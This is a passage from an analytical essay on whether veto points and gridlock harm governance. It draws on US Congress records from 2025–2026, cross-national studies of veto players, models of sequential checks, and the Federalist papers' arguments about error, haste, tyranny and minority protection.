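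The Center for Effective Lawmaking also finds more activity than the headlines suggest. In the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, the center's directors report that the 118th Congress passed over 200 bills as separate laws in 2024 and about another 200 inside larger packages. That was nearly as many as the previous Congress, despite a long fight over who should be speaker of the House. The center gives important bills more weight, but it counts only bills that passed, so its figures can't show how many major problems Congress left alone. Congress could pass hundreds of useful measures on subjects such as veterans' benefits and water rights and still make no progress on immigration for twenty years.

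### Unified control in 2025 and 2026

Republicans began 2025 with the presidency and majorities of 220–215 in the House and 53–47 in the Senate. Under Krehbiel's model, a party in that position should struggle to pass its program except where it can avoid the filibuster, and the record fits this well. Budget rules protected the One Big Beautiful Bill Act from a filibuster, and it passed 51–50 in the Senate and 218–214 in the House. A law canceling spending on foreign aid and public broadcasting was also exempt, as were 22 resolutions overturning agency rules. Together, these measures account for 24 of the 68 laws Trump signed in 2025.

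Most of the others were narrow, such as land transfers, medals and changes to veterans' programs. But Congress also passed a 48-page law on stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the value of the dollar) and, in July 2026, a 139-page housing law. Gridlock was far from total, even where the majority needed votes from the other party.

Government funding bills were not exempt from the filibuster, which led to the longest shutdown in American history. ABA Journal's *ABA Advocacy* recounts that Senate Democrats wanted any funding bill to extend expiring subsidies for health insurance bought under the Affordable Care Act. Republicans refused, and funding lapsed on October 1, 2025. Food assistance stopped for millions of households, and a shortage of air traffic controllers and airport security staff delayed flights. The shutdown ended after 43 days, when several Democratic senators voted for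 a bill that funded the government until the end of January.

The Democrats could block the funding bill, but they did not get the subsidies extended, and the subsidies expired. A veto is less useful when blocking a bill leads to an outcome that the blockers also dislike. Nearly every senator prefers an open government to a closed one, so Krehbiel's theory correctly implies that they will reach a deal. It can't predict how long each side will wait for the other to give way. The filibuster also did not cause all the delay. House Republican leaders kept their chamber out of session for about 40 days during the dispute, and Trump did not sign the act that funded the Department of Homeland Security until April 30, 2026, seven months into the budget year.

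House members also showed that a majority can overcome a practical veto. Speaker Mike Johnson had resisted a vote on a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A majority of members signed a petition that forced the bill onto the floor, and it became law in November 2025.

The filibuster can block a majority of senators, but it may sometimes protect a majority of the public, because every state has two senators regardless of its population. GovTrack calculates that the senators who voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act represented only 44 percent of the population, while those who voted for the Affordable Care Act represented 62 percent. Fukuyama is concerned with electoral majorities, and these figures complicate the idea that the filibuster mainly frustrates them.

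The 119th Congress passed few laws, but a list of laws can't measure gridlock because it leaves out the issues on which Congress did nothing. Someone would have to repeat Binder's work for the agenda of 2025 and 2026 to determine whether this Congress was more gridlocked than the one of 2011–12.

### A test in 2027

By December 2, 2026, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats in the midterm elections, with one race in Minnesota and two in Louisiana undecided (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the party will have 56 Senate seats and that its House majority is the largest since the election of 1990. From January 2027, a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president.

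Party control will therefore change, while the distance between the parties will probably stay about the same. If Mayhew is right, Congress should pass about as many major laws in 2027 and 2028 as in the previous two years. Jones's equation implies that passing laws will be harder. When the president's party holds 53 percent of Senate seats, as in 2025, the tipping point is a polarization of about 79. At 44 percent, it drops to about 54, so bills that a unified government would probably have passed should start to fail.

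The first bills will show whether the filibuster or the president's veto is the main obstacle. Democrats plan early votes to reverse the Medicaid cuts and restore the health insurance subsidies, and they can pass both in the House without any Republicans. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to end debate, unless they used the budget rules that Republicans used in 2025. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Abolishing the filibuster would not reduce those numbers.

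Two years will not settle the argument, because a single Congress is only one observation, and the open presidential election in 2028 gives both parties a reason to wait for a better bargaining position. A simple count of laws would be especially misleading. The 119th Congress passed so few that its successor could easily pass more while leaving more of the important issues unresolved.

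## Do countries with more veto players govern worse?

We can't tell from the history of Congress alone whether vetoes cause bad government, because the formal vetoes in Washington have barely changed. Comparing democracies is a better test, since some have more veto players than others. Tsebelis's theory implies only that laws change less where many veto players disagree. For Fukuyama's argument to hold, such countries must also be governed worse, and slow lawmaking doesn't prove that they are.

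### Labor laws in Western Europe

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested his theory on laws about working time and working conditions in 15 Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. In parliamentary countries the veto players are mostly the parties in government, so he expected coalitions to pass fewer significant laws if they had many parties or if their parties were ideologically far apart. He expected more laws from governments that lasted longer, and from governments that differed sharply from their predecessors, because the latter would inherit more laws they disliked. He identified the significant laws from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labor law.

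The evidence supported these expectations, but it covered only 75 laws, an average of five per country over the decade. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) point out in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* that when Tsebelis looked at each type of government separately, the distance between parties had a statistically significant effect only in minimal winning coalitions, which lose their majority if any party leaves.

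A minority government needs opposition votes, so parties outside the cabinet can also block its laws. An oversized coalition can pass laws without the votes of one of its parties. Tsebelis still counts every cabinet party as a veto player. He argues that ignoring a partner can break up a coalition, and that a minority government usually sits in the political center, where it can look for allies on either side.

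Angelova and colleagues repeated the test with far more data. They read over 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and recorded about 5,600 reforms of social, labor, economic and tax policy in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Across all types of government, the distance between the governing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. But in minimal winning coalitions, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed to about 14 when they were furthest apart. An average gap meant about two fewer reforms a year, while a recession added more than three.

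The count gives every reform equal weight. For example, when Germany overhauled its labor market in the early 2000s, a job subsidy for older workers and looser employment protection for them counted as two reforms. The main analysis also leaves out presidents and upper chambers, because in these countries they can block only some laws. Germany's upper chamber vetoed the first two bills of that overhaul in 2002, though the lower chamber could overrule one of the vetoes. The study is therefore good evidence about coalition parties but weak evidence about a Senate or a presidential veto.

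Other tests of the theory have had mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) found that veto players limited ministers' ability to reform labor markets in line with their parties' goals. But Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of how 17 democracies ratified international labor conventions that found no support for the theory, and a study of Irish laws since 1949 that found only a marginal effect.

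### Doctors and health insurance

Case studies can show how a veto works, which a count of laws can't. Immergut's *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990) compared health reform in Switzerland, France and Sweden. In 1929 all three governments did little more than subsidize voluntary insurance run by mutual societies. By 1970 Sweden had national health insurance and paid its hospital doctors a salary, France had national insurance and controls on doctors' fees, and Switzerland had neither. Leading private doctors in all three countries had opposed these changes.

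The strength of the medical profession doesn't explain the difference. Swedish doctors lost the most, though they should have had the most bargaining power. They were the scarcest, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 compared with 710 in Switzerland, and more than 90 percent of them belonged to a single association. Swiss doctors won the most concessions without ever going on strike.

Immergut attributes the results to differences in where opponents could overturn government decisions. In Switzerland, they could force a referendum. After the Second World War, one chamber of the Swiss parliament voted unanimously for a law that included compulsory insurance for people on low incomes, and the other passed it with three votes against. Doctors, employers and farmers campaigned against the law, and voters rejected it in 1949.

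The defeat also affected laws that never went to a referendum. When the Swiss government tried again in 1961, it left out compulsory insurance and limits on fees to avoid one. Chiropractors then collected nearly 400,000 signatures and won coverage of their treatments, over the medical association's objections. Such concessions are close to what Teles means by a toll booth.

In Sweden the Social Democrats usually controlled both chambers of parliament, so a cabinet decision was close to final. Interest groups sat on the commissions that drafted laws, but they had no later chance to block a law they disliked. The medical association said in 1946 that it preferred voluntary insurance, then accepted the compulsory kind. Still, in 1948 the government dropped a plan to put all doctors on salary because it feared losing the next election.

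France gives the strongest evidence because its constitution changed while its doctors stayed the same. Under the Fourth Republic, governments depended on unstable majorities in parliament, and several of the parties they needed had doctors among their deputies. No party dared to introduce a bill to regulate doctors' fees. The 1958 constitution let the executive legislate by decree, and within two years Charles de Gaulle's government had imposed fee controls and begun to move hospital doctors to full-time salaried work. The doctors challenged the reforms in court, lobbied parliament and began an administrative strike, all without success.

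These cases support Tsebelis better than they support Fukuyama. De Gaulle's government kept its decrees even though, according to Immergut, absolute majorities in both chambers wanted new laws on doctors' relations with the insurance funds. Removing a veto point in France made policy easier to change, but it didn't bring policy closer to what elected representatives wanted. In Switzerland, a majority of those who voted in 1949 blocked the insurance law, though Immergut notes that turnout averages about 40 percent and that better-off people vote more. Swiss policy in 1970 differed from Swedish policy but wasn't necessarily worse.

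Later research suggests that the effect of veto points is less automatic than it seemed. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary in the 2000s and concludes that an opposition's ability to use a veto point depends on how stable the parties' relations are with each other and with voters. The political scientist Jacob Hacker studied health care in five rich democracies, including Britain and the United States. He found that major structural reforms often changed surprisingly little, while large changes happened without any reform as people adapted locally to cost controls. A country may therefore be changing faster than its few new laws suggest.

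### Constraints and economic growth

Many economists worry about the opposite problem, a government that can change the rules too easily. A company may not build a power station if the next government could seize it or double its taxes. In *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, Henisz (2000) built an index of political constraints, covering up to 157 countries from 1960 to 1994, to find out whether vetoes reassure investors.

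The index estimates how hard it is to change policy. Henisz assumes that the existing policy and each actor's favorite policy fall at random points on a line from 0 to 1. A country scores 0 if nobody can stop its ruler. If a legislature must also agree, the ruler, the legislature and the existing policy can fall in six equally likely orders on the line. In two of them, the existing policy lies between the two actors, so they can't agree on any change and Henisz gives a score of 1. In the other four, both actors want to move policy in the same direction and would both accept policies on about half of the line, so the score is ½. The average is (1 + 1 + 4 × ½) / 6, or 0.67.

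| Independent actors who must agree | Index |
|---|---|
| Executive alone | 0 |
| Executive and one legislative chamber | 0.67 |
| The same, plus courts | 0.80 |
| The same, plus regional governments | 0.87 |
| The same, plus a second chamber | 0.90 |

Henisz then adjusts the score for party control. A legislature run by the executive's own party counts as a weaker check, especially if that party holds nearly all the seats. Division makes a friendly legislature a stronger check and an opposition legislature a weaker one. In 1990, for instance, opponents of Bolivia's president controlled both chambers, but they were so fragmented that Bolivia scored only 0.21.

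Henisz estimated that a country that raised its score by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between El Salvador and Taiwan, would grow 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points faster a year, depending on the statistical method. After 30 years, it would be roughly 15 to 30 percent richer than without the increase. Research on investment has similar findings. Productivity growth in Poland and Argentina became steadier after they adopted strong constraints on the executive. *Institutions volatility and investment* estimates that without this added stability, their investment inflows would have been less than half of what they were.

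This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks vetoes are harmful in general, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the United States has too many. The index gives most of its points for the first veto added to the executive and hardly any for the fourth, so it mainly separates countries with some constraint on their rulers from countries with none. In 1990 the United States scored 0.83 and New Zealand 0.73, although the government controlled New Zealand's single legislative chamber. New Zealand scored so high partly because Henisz counted its courts as a veto player, even though its judges cannot strike down a statute. An alternative version that also considers who appointed the judges gives the United States 0.76 and New Zealand 0.40.

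A later version of the index has the opposite fault. It omits courts and regional governments for lack of data, and Henisz (2015) acknowledges in *POLCON_2005 Codebook* that this narrows the differences among highly constrained countries. NBER's *Political Constraint Dataset (POLCON)* praises the index for its clear rules but notes that it rests on strong assumptions about each actor's veto power.

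Henisz also accepts that constraints can lock in bad policies, citing German labor law and Brazilian public finance. He finds that the benefits outweigh this drawback on average, across a sample that includes many dictatorships. Both he and Fukuyama could be right if the first few vetoes protect investors and later ones mostly cause delay.

Accountability may also explain some of the benefits attributed to constraints. Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti studied how economies recovered after a forced devaluation, when a government can no longer defend the value of its currency. How broadly a leader was accountable predicted recovery more reliably than the obstacles to changing policy did. Dictatorships usually have few vetoes and leaders who answer to few people, so in a study that measures only vetoes, the effect of accountability can easily look like an effect of vetoes.

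### Rating governments

The World Bank's government effectiveness score comes closer to what Fukuyama means by state capacity. It combines surveys of businesses and households with expert ratings of things like public services, the civil service and the quality of policymaking. Most countries score between −2.5 and 2.5. Around 2000 the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Denmark were all close to the top, but by the early 2020s a gap had opened between them.

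| Country | Who can block a national law | Change in score from about 2000 to the early 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | two chambers, the president and the courts | down by roughly half a point |
| Britain | usually one governing party | down by roughly half a point |
| Germany | coalition parties, the courts and, for many laws, the upper chamber | down by roughly half a point |
| Switzerland | two equal chambers, and voters in a referendum | little change, still near the top |
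| Denmark | a majority of its single chamber | little change, still near the top |

The number of veto players doesn't explain this pattern. Britain has the fewest and declined about as much as the United States. Switzerland has some of the strongest veto points in Europe and is rated about as highly as Denmark. Five countries are too few to disprove the theory, but Switzerland shows that a country can have many vetoes and an excellent reputation for government.

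John Gerring and Strom Thacker offer an explanation that fits Denmark well in *A Centripetal Theory of Democratic Governance* (2008). They argue that good government needs institutions that include many groups but leave the final decision to one central authority. These institutions are a unitary state, a parliamentary government and proportional representation. Comparing many countries over several decades, they found that democracies with a longer history of these institutions tended to do better on a range of measures of political, economic and human development.

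Proportional representation usually gives several parties a share of power, so the system they favor may have more partisan veto players than Britain does, but it has fewer independent institutions that can stop a decision afterward. Immergut's account of Sweden suggests why this might matter. Groups that took part in the negotiations and had no later chance of a veto had good reason to compromise. Switzerland, which is federal and holds frequent referendums, does not fit this pattern.

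These comparisons depend on how reliable the ratings are. They are accurate enough to separate a competent state from a failing one, but their margins of error often make the order of similar countries meaningless. The World Bank has traditionally set the world average at zero each year, so a country's score can fall because others improved. Experts may also assume that a rich country is well run. Henisz thinks commercial risk ratings have a similar problem, because they also reflect causes of growth other than political institutions. He found that these ratings took up to five years to reflect political transitions in countries such as South Korea and Peru, if they reflected them at all. A fall in the American score might also result from widely reported government shutdowns, even if most agencies work as well as before.

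The same uncertainty appears in a January 2026 debate between Cowen and Fukuyama, published as The UnPopulist's *Does America Need a Deeper State to Save It*. Fukuyama repeated his view that distrust of government has kept the American state weak. Cowen replied that American state capacity has not been that weak historically, citing the atom bomb, the moon landing and government's part in American leadership in aviation and computers. He added that many state governments work quite well and that the country would easily rank among the world's ten best. Fukuyama had also planned to use the moon landing as an example. In his view, capacity grew from the Pendleton Act through the New Deal and peaked decades ago.

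Cowen compared the United States with other countries, while Fukuyama compared it with its own past. The World Bank's ratings put the United States outside the top ten, which counts against Cowen, but they don't measure the ability to carry out enormous projects, where a large, rich country has an advantage. The ratings begin only in 1996, so they can't confirm Fukuyama's date. The atomic bomb and the moon landing came by 1969, so they fit both Fukuyama's account of a peak and Cowen's confidence.

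### Why causation is hard to establish

The world has only a few dozen long-established democracies, and they differ in wealth, size and history as well as in their vetoes, which makes the effect of vetoes hard to isolate. Angelova and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing governments within the same country, so that a lasting national trait such as a strong civil service can't distort the result. This method can measure the effect of coalitions, because they change with elections. But it can't measure the effect of lasting constitutional features, such as an upper chamber whose powers stayed the same throughout the period.

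Countries also choose their own vetoes. Groups that distrust each other will demand the power to block decisions, and their distrust may make the country hard to govern under any constitution. Vetoes would then appear to cause problems that came from the distrust. Vetoes can also look less harmful than they are, because a country whose groups cooperate easily can have many vetoes that they seldom abuse. That may be part of the reason Switzerland does so well.

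Countries may also get rid of the vetoes that do the most damage. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) examined 21 advanced democracies from 1955 to 2015. They argue that institutions with the same formal veto differ greatly in how much they restrict lawmaking and cabinet choice, and they look for the conditions under which such an institution can have influence without provoking demands for its reform. If the most obstructive institutions tend not to last, comparing those that survive will make vetoes look less harmful than they are.

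Studying a rule change within one political system avoids some of these difficulties. Tsebelis gives the example of the Single European Act of 1987, which allowed the governments of what is now the European Union to pass many laws by a qualified majority, where previously any one government could block them. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. But the governments had already endorsed a plan for that market in 1985. They gave up their vetoes partly because they wanted these laws, and might have passed many of them anyway, though more slowly.

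## What do veto points protect against?

Early defenders of the American Constitution expected its checks to stop some good laws, but thought the protection against bad laws was worth it. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays, to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. In *The Federalist 73*, Hamilton (1788) anticipated the objection that a president who can veto bad laws can also veto good ones. He answered that stopping a number of bad laws would amply make up for "defeating a few good laws".

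Hamilton's answer depended on his view of the 1780s. State legislatures were changing their laws so often that he thought any institution that kept existing law in place would do more good than harm. Someone who thinks Congress now does too little can fairly ask for better reasons. Hamilton gives them in the same essay, where he says a veto guards against bad laws passed "through haste, inadvertence, or design". A veto can therefore protect against both error and deliberate abuse, the worst form of which is tyranny.

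### Error

Hamilton argued that mistakes become less likely the more often people examine a measure and the more their situations differ. His argument did not assume that a president would be wiser than Congress. Two centuries later, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the mathematics of such checks in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985). They compared a "hierarchy", in which a proposal must satisfy every reviewer, with a "polyarchy", in which any one reviewer can approve it. In their model, the reviewers all want the same thing, but they sometimes reject good proposals and accept bad ones.

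Suppose each check passes 90 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones, and the checks make their mistakes independently.

| Checks in a row | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 35% | almost none |

Going from one check to three blocks 27 more of every 100 bad proposals, but also 17 more of every 100 good ones. Going from three to ten blocks another 38 good proposals and fewer than three more bad ones.

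The best number of checks depends on how much harm a bad law does compared with the benefit of a good one. Call this ratio H, and suppose that good and bad proposals are equally common. If a proposal already has to pass n checks, one more check will stop 70 percent of the bad proposals that are left and 10 percent of the good ones. It is worth adding if

H × 0.3ⁿ × 0.7 > 0.9ⁿ × 0.1, which simplifies to 7H > 3ⁿ.

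| Harm from one bad law, if a good law gains 1 | Best number of checks | Net gain from 100 proposals | Net gain with ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 45 | 17 |
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 17 |
| 10 | 4 | 29 | 17 |
| 100 | 6 | 23 | 17 |

A law ten times as harmful justifies only about two more checks. Ten checks make sense only if a bad law does at least 2,800 times as much harm as a good law does good. A law that lets a president cancel elections might meet that standard, but a plan to dredge a harbor would not. One more check is also justified if bad proposals go from being as common as good ones to three times as common.

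In a polyarchy, a proposal that one reviewer rejects can still pass if another approves it. With two reviewers, 99 percent of good proposals and 51 percent of bad ones would pass. Requiring both to approve changes the result only when they disagree, which they do on 18 percent of good proposals and 42 percent of bad ones. Rejecting those proposals is therefore better unless good ones are much more common or more valuable. So a government with many offices can still have very weak checks. The financial regulators that Fukuyama lists, for example, resemble a polyarchy when a bank can choose among them. If each of nine regulators would approve a dangerous product 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one approves it is 96 percent.

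Giving every reviewer a veto often uses their judgment poorly. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also consider committees in which only a set number of members must approve a proposal. If four out of five must agree, 92 percent of good proposals pass and only 3 percent of bad ones. If three reviewers each have a veto, they stop about as many bad proposals but pass only 73 percent of the good ones. With five reviewers, giving each a veto is better than requiring four approvals only if H is above about 12. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, likewise finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

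Successive checks save work because later reviewers see only the proposals that earlier ones have passed. If half of 100 proposals are good, three successive checks require 205 reviews, while a committee of five requires 500.

Adding a check can also make the earlier ones more lenient. Sah and Stiglitz show that reviewers in a hierarchy should use looser standards than those in a polyarchy, because someone else will catch some of their mistakes. Legislators may even vote for a bill they would not want to become law. In January 2016 Congress passed a repeal of much of the Affordable Care Act, knowing that President Obama would veto it. In 2017, when the president was ready to sign a repeal, the Senate rejected one.

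The arithmetic changes most when checks all miss the same flaws. Suppose one bad proposal in five has a flaw that no reviewer can see, so it passes each check as easily as a good proposal would. The other four pass each check only 15 percent of the time. A single check still lets through 30 percent of bad proposals, but three now let through 15 percent instead of 2.7 percent, and ten let through 7 percent. By the third check, nearly all the remaining bad proposals have the hidden flaw, so each further check rejects them at the same rate as good ones and adds delay without improving the laws that pass.

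Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 62*, argued that two chambers are less likely to combine for a bad purpose the more they differ. For catching errors, the useful difference is in what the chambers know. Two chambers with the same goals but different sources of information could correct each other without widening the range of policies that cannot be changed in Tsebelis's model.

Polarized parties have different goals. If the opposition votes against everything the majority proposes, its votes don't indicate which proposals are good. If one disciplined party controls both chambers and the presidency, all three may miss the same errors. Polarization can therefore make checks both more obstructive and worse at catching errors.

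### Haste

In *The Federalist 63*, Madison (1788) argued that a senate can protect people against their own "temporary errors and delusions". He recalled that Athens had condemned citizens to drink hemlock one day and put up statues to them the next. He wanted a small senate with long terms to suspend such decisions until people had calmed down.

James Madison wrote in Federalist No. 63 that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" should prevail in the end. This supports delaying a decision but doesn't justify blocking it permanently. The British House of Lords, which can delay most bills for about a year, fits that argument better than the US Senate filibuster, which has no time limit.

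Changing laws often can do harm even when each new law is good. In *The Federalist 62*, Madison wrote that no prudent merchant would enter a new trade if the law might forbid it before he could carry out his plans. He thought that unstable laws favored the "moneyed few", who could follow each change and profit from it. Baumgartner's study of lobbying suggests that wealthy interests also do well when laws stay the same.

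Madison blamed instability for laws too long to read and too incoherent to understand, and Teles blames vetoes for a similar problem. Both could be right, because in Kawai and colleagues' model, complexity grows when power changes hands often and also when lawmaking is slow.

Britain's "mini-budget" is a modern case of haste. On September 23, 2022, less than three weeks after Liz Truss became prime minister, her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion a year in tax cuts without saying how the government would pay for them. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, offered to prepare a forecast, but Kwarteng did not commission one for the announcement. He had already dismissed the Treasury's most senior civil servant. Truss later acknowledged that the full cabinet had not discussed abolishing the top rate of income tax, one of the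 most controversial measures.

Investors sold the pound and British government bonds:

- **September 26:** The pound fell to a record low against the dollar.
- **September 28:** The Bank of England began buying bonds to stop a spiral in which falling prices forced pension funds to sell more of them.
- **October 3:** The government dropped the plan to abolish the top rate.
- **October 14:** Truss dismissed Kwarteng and gave up her plan to cancel a rise in corporation tax.
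- **October 17:** The new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the remaining tax cuts.
- **October 20:** Truss announced her resignation.

None of the steps that Truss and Kwarteng skipped was a veto. The cabinet, Treasury officials and the OBR could have warned them and made it embarrassing to go ahead, but the government could still have announced the same cuts. The case is good evidence for making a government hear advice before it acts, but weaker evidence for giving someone else the power to refuse. Parliament chose to strengthen advice in 2024, when it passed a law to ensure that the OBR assesses any very large tax or spending measure.

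Britain's concentration of power gave the announcement more weight than an American president's budget proposal carries, but it also helped the government correct the mistake. Hunt reversed most of the plan 24 days after the announcement, without needing the agreement of a second chamber or a president from another party. In the United States, the vetoes that make a bad tax law harder to pass also make it harder to repeal.

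Whether quick correction is good enough depends on how much harm happens first. Within weeks of the mini-budget, the average rate on a new two-year fixed mortgage rose from under 5 percent to more than 6. Interest rates were rising in many countries, so the mini-budget caused only part of the rise, but families who took out a fixed mortgage that October kept the higher rate after the government reversed the policy. In Madison's Athenian example, no later vote could undo the execution. Delay is therefore most valuable before decisions that a government cannot take back.

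### Tyranny

Madison (1788) defined tyranny in *The Federalist 47* as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, even if they are elected. He did not think the branches had to be completely separate. The French philosopher Montesquieu, the leading authority on the subject, had modeled his theory on Britain, where the king could veto laws and appointed the judges. Madison concluded that liberty is in danger when whoever holds the whole power of one branch also holds the whole power of another.

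A written rule won't keep the branches of government separate unless someone has a reason to enforce it. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison (1788) therefore wanted officials to have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the other branches. He saw elections as the main control on government and these arrangements as "auxiliary precautions". The plan depends on members of Congress wanting to protect its power. Events in 2025 suggested that members whose careers depend on the president's party may not want to.

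It is also hard to measure how well such checks work, because a count of vetoes would miss the abuses that the threat of a veto prevented. Hamilton expected the veto to have this deterrent effect, since people with bad plans often give them up when they expect resistance.

Dividing power can also protect a country from rulers who are merely incompetent. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares society to a fortune divided among investment managers. Suppose that if one manager invested the whole fortune, the return would typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. If 25 such managers each invested an equal share independently, the total return would typically differ by only 2 points.

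By this reasoning, highly centralized countries should include both great successes and disasters, and Sah contrasts Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore with Idi Amin's Uganda. A bad ruler can also do lasting damage, because a country that has lost its credit and much of its capital may take a long time to recover.

But each of Sah's managers acts alone, so his argument supports giving states and cities their own areas of responsibility more than it supports making them all agree on one decision. He also warns that coordination almost always causes delay.

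In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. They compared two costs:

- **External costs** are the losses a person expects from decisions that others make against his will. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because he can then refuse.
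- **Decision costs** are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and they rise steeply near unanimity, because each person can hold out for a better deal.

The best rule minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Suppose x is the share of the group that must agree, external costs are A(1 − x)², and decision costs are Bx². The sum is lowest when x = A / (A + B), so half the group should have to agree if A and B are equal, and 90 percent if A is nine times as large as B.

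Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a bare majority. They thought people might sensibly require broader agreement to take away property than to conduct routine business. This supports strong vetoes over some decisions, but it counts against the American practice of sending a bill to name a post office through the House, the Senate and the president, just like a tax law.

Vetoes can also help the government they constrain. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that this happened in England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt. Lenders had little protection if the king changed the terms. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent more consistently, and many members of Parliament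 had an interest in repayment. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent by 1739.

Historians and economists have questioned whether the new constitution caused these changes. Gregory Clark examined returns on land and other private investments from 1540 to 1800 and found no sign that the revolution of 1688 had made property more secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades afterward, and that wars affected them strongly.

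The political scientist David Stasavage argued that lenders had more confidence when the Whigs, the party closer to government creditors, were in power. A veto reassures lenders only if the people who hold it want the debt repaid. England also became much better at collecting taxes, which may explain part of what North and Weingast attributed to constraints.

### Whom do vetoes protect?

In *The Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) feared that a majority with a shared passion or interest would violate the rights of others. Instead of vetoes, he recommended a large republic with so many different groups that an unjust majority would rarely form. He worried less about minorities with bad aims, because the majority could defeat them "by regular vote". A rule that lets a minority block the majority removes that protection. In *The Federalist 22*, Hamilton likewise called it a poison to give a minority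 a veto over the majority.

The Senate filibuster had the effect the two men feared. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and southern senators stopped all of them with a filibuster or the threat of one. Congress did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 became law only after the Senate voted 71–29 to end more than two months of debate. The senators who used the filibuster this way were a minority in Congress, and they used it to protect white rule over Black southerners, a minority who mostly could not vote.

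Hamilton argued that preventing many bad laws is worth losing a few good ones, which assumes that the existing law is tolerable. Where the law leaves people without protection from violence, a veto of a bill to protect them preserves an existing injustice.

Buchanan and Tullock's diagram has a related weakness, because it emphasizes the harm a group does by acting against someone's wishes and mostly leaves out the harm of failing to act. The political scientist Douglas Rae treated the two harms as equally bad in a 1969 article. Suppose five people vote on proposals, and each is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, independently of the others.

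| Votes needed to act | Chance that a given member gets the outcome he opposes |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 31% |
| 4 of 5 | 38% |
| 5 of 5 | 47% |

A unanimity rule never forces a change on anyone, but it blocks changes people want so often that simple majority rule is safer overall. Someone who fears getting a law they don't want much more than missing one they do could still reasonably prefer unanimity.

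In *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004), the political scientist Anthony McGann argued that majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rule does. Suppose three equal groups divide $90 and any two can decide. If the first two take $45 each, the third can offer one of them $50 and keep $40. The losing group can therefore hope to join a later majority, so the winners have reason to treat it with some care. If all three had to agree, whichever group already had the most money could keep it forever. A supermajority rule protects only minorities that prefer the existing policy.

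McGann's argument works best when groups can change allies. In Northern Ireland, unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, controlled the regional parliament from 1921 to 1972. The mainly Catholic nationalists had almost no chance of joining a majority, so majority rule gave them little protection against discrimination.

Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement gave both unionists and nationalists a way to block decisions in a new assembly. In 2015 a narrow majority of the assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the largest unionist party used this veto to stop it. The veto made it safer for nationalists to share a government, but it also let one party block a right for gay couples, who were a minority in both communities.

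Courts seem a better protection for such minorities, because judges do not need their votes. Madison doubted that an authority independent of society would be reliable, since it might take the majority's side or turn against everyone. The Supreme Court's record partly supports his doubt. In 1883 it struck down a federal law that protected Black Americans from racial discrimination in hotels, theaters and public transport. In 1954 it used the same kind of power for their benefit when it ruled against segregated schools.

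In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to letting courts overrule legislatures on questions of rights. He argued that reasonable people, including judges, disagree about what rights require. Judges settle their disagreements by voting, so the decision of a majority of nine appointed lawyers replaces that of a majority of elected representatives.

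Waldron limited his argument to societies with working democratic institutions and a general commitment to rights. The American South at the time of *Brown* did not meet those conditions.

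## Does gridlock push presidents to act alone?

In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), the political scientist Juan Linz argued that deadlock is especially dangerous where voters elect a president and a legislature separately. Both can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle settles which should win when they disagree. A parliament can end the conflict by voting the government out, but a president has a fixed term. Linz feared that one side would then try to get around the constitution, as presidents and generals had often done in Latin America. Tsebelis similarly expected that failure to change policy would bring down governments in parliamentary systems and whole regimes in presidential ones.

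The United States was the obvious exception, and Linz thought its undisciplined parties helped explain why. A president without a majority could still find votes in the other party. If Linz was right, polarization has removed part of what kept the American system safe.

### Do deadlocked democracies collapse?

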